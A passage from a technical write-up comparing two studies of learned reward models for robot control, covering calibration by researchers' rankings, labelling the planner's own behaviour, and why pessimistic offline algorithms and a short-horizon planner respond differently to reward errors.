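Most of the calibration rankings came from the true return, which a real robot wouldn't have. When one researcher ranked the pairs instead, the rule relied too heavily on the reward model trained on that person's own labels, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. A person who calibrates a reward model trained on their own labels can't detect the mistakes they share with it. The other researcher's rankings led to almost no search and 10 successes. With the first researcher's rankings, correcting for the many ties also restored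 10 successes.

Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 artificial comparisons of recorded behaviour, let the planner use it, and collected 250 more comparisons from the resulting runs. With the same total of 500 labels, hard search on the drawer scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's 898 and about the same as the result from 2,000 labels of recorded behaviour.

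### Why the two tests came out differently

Li and colleagues' most robust algorithms penalized leaving the data, whereas the basic planner could seek out unfamiliar states that its reward model overrated. The planner also looked only 20 steps ahead, while a pessimistic critic with a discount factor of 0.99 still gives considerable weight to leaving the data 100 steps later.

The rewards also had different kinds of errors, which helps explain how a policy can do well with a completely wrong reward but fail with a mostly accurate one. A reward of zero everywhere gives the actor no high values to seek out, and even a negated reward may do only limited harm if the actor has to stay close to decent logged behaviour. The planner's reward models were right about most comparisons, but their remaining errors affected the choice between similar plans.

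The results also depended on how well the starting policy performed. In Hopper, the recorded policies often fell, so an actor could improve a lot just by keeping its balance. On the arm tasks, the cloned policy already succeeded every time, so planning could do little to improve the results but could make them much worse.

The cautious ensemble comes closest to adding pessimism to the planner, and its mixed results suggest pessimism would solve only part of the problem. Training a pessimistic offline algorithm on the planner's learned rewards would test the two explanations together, but neither study did this.
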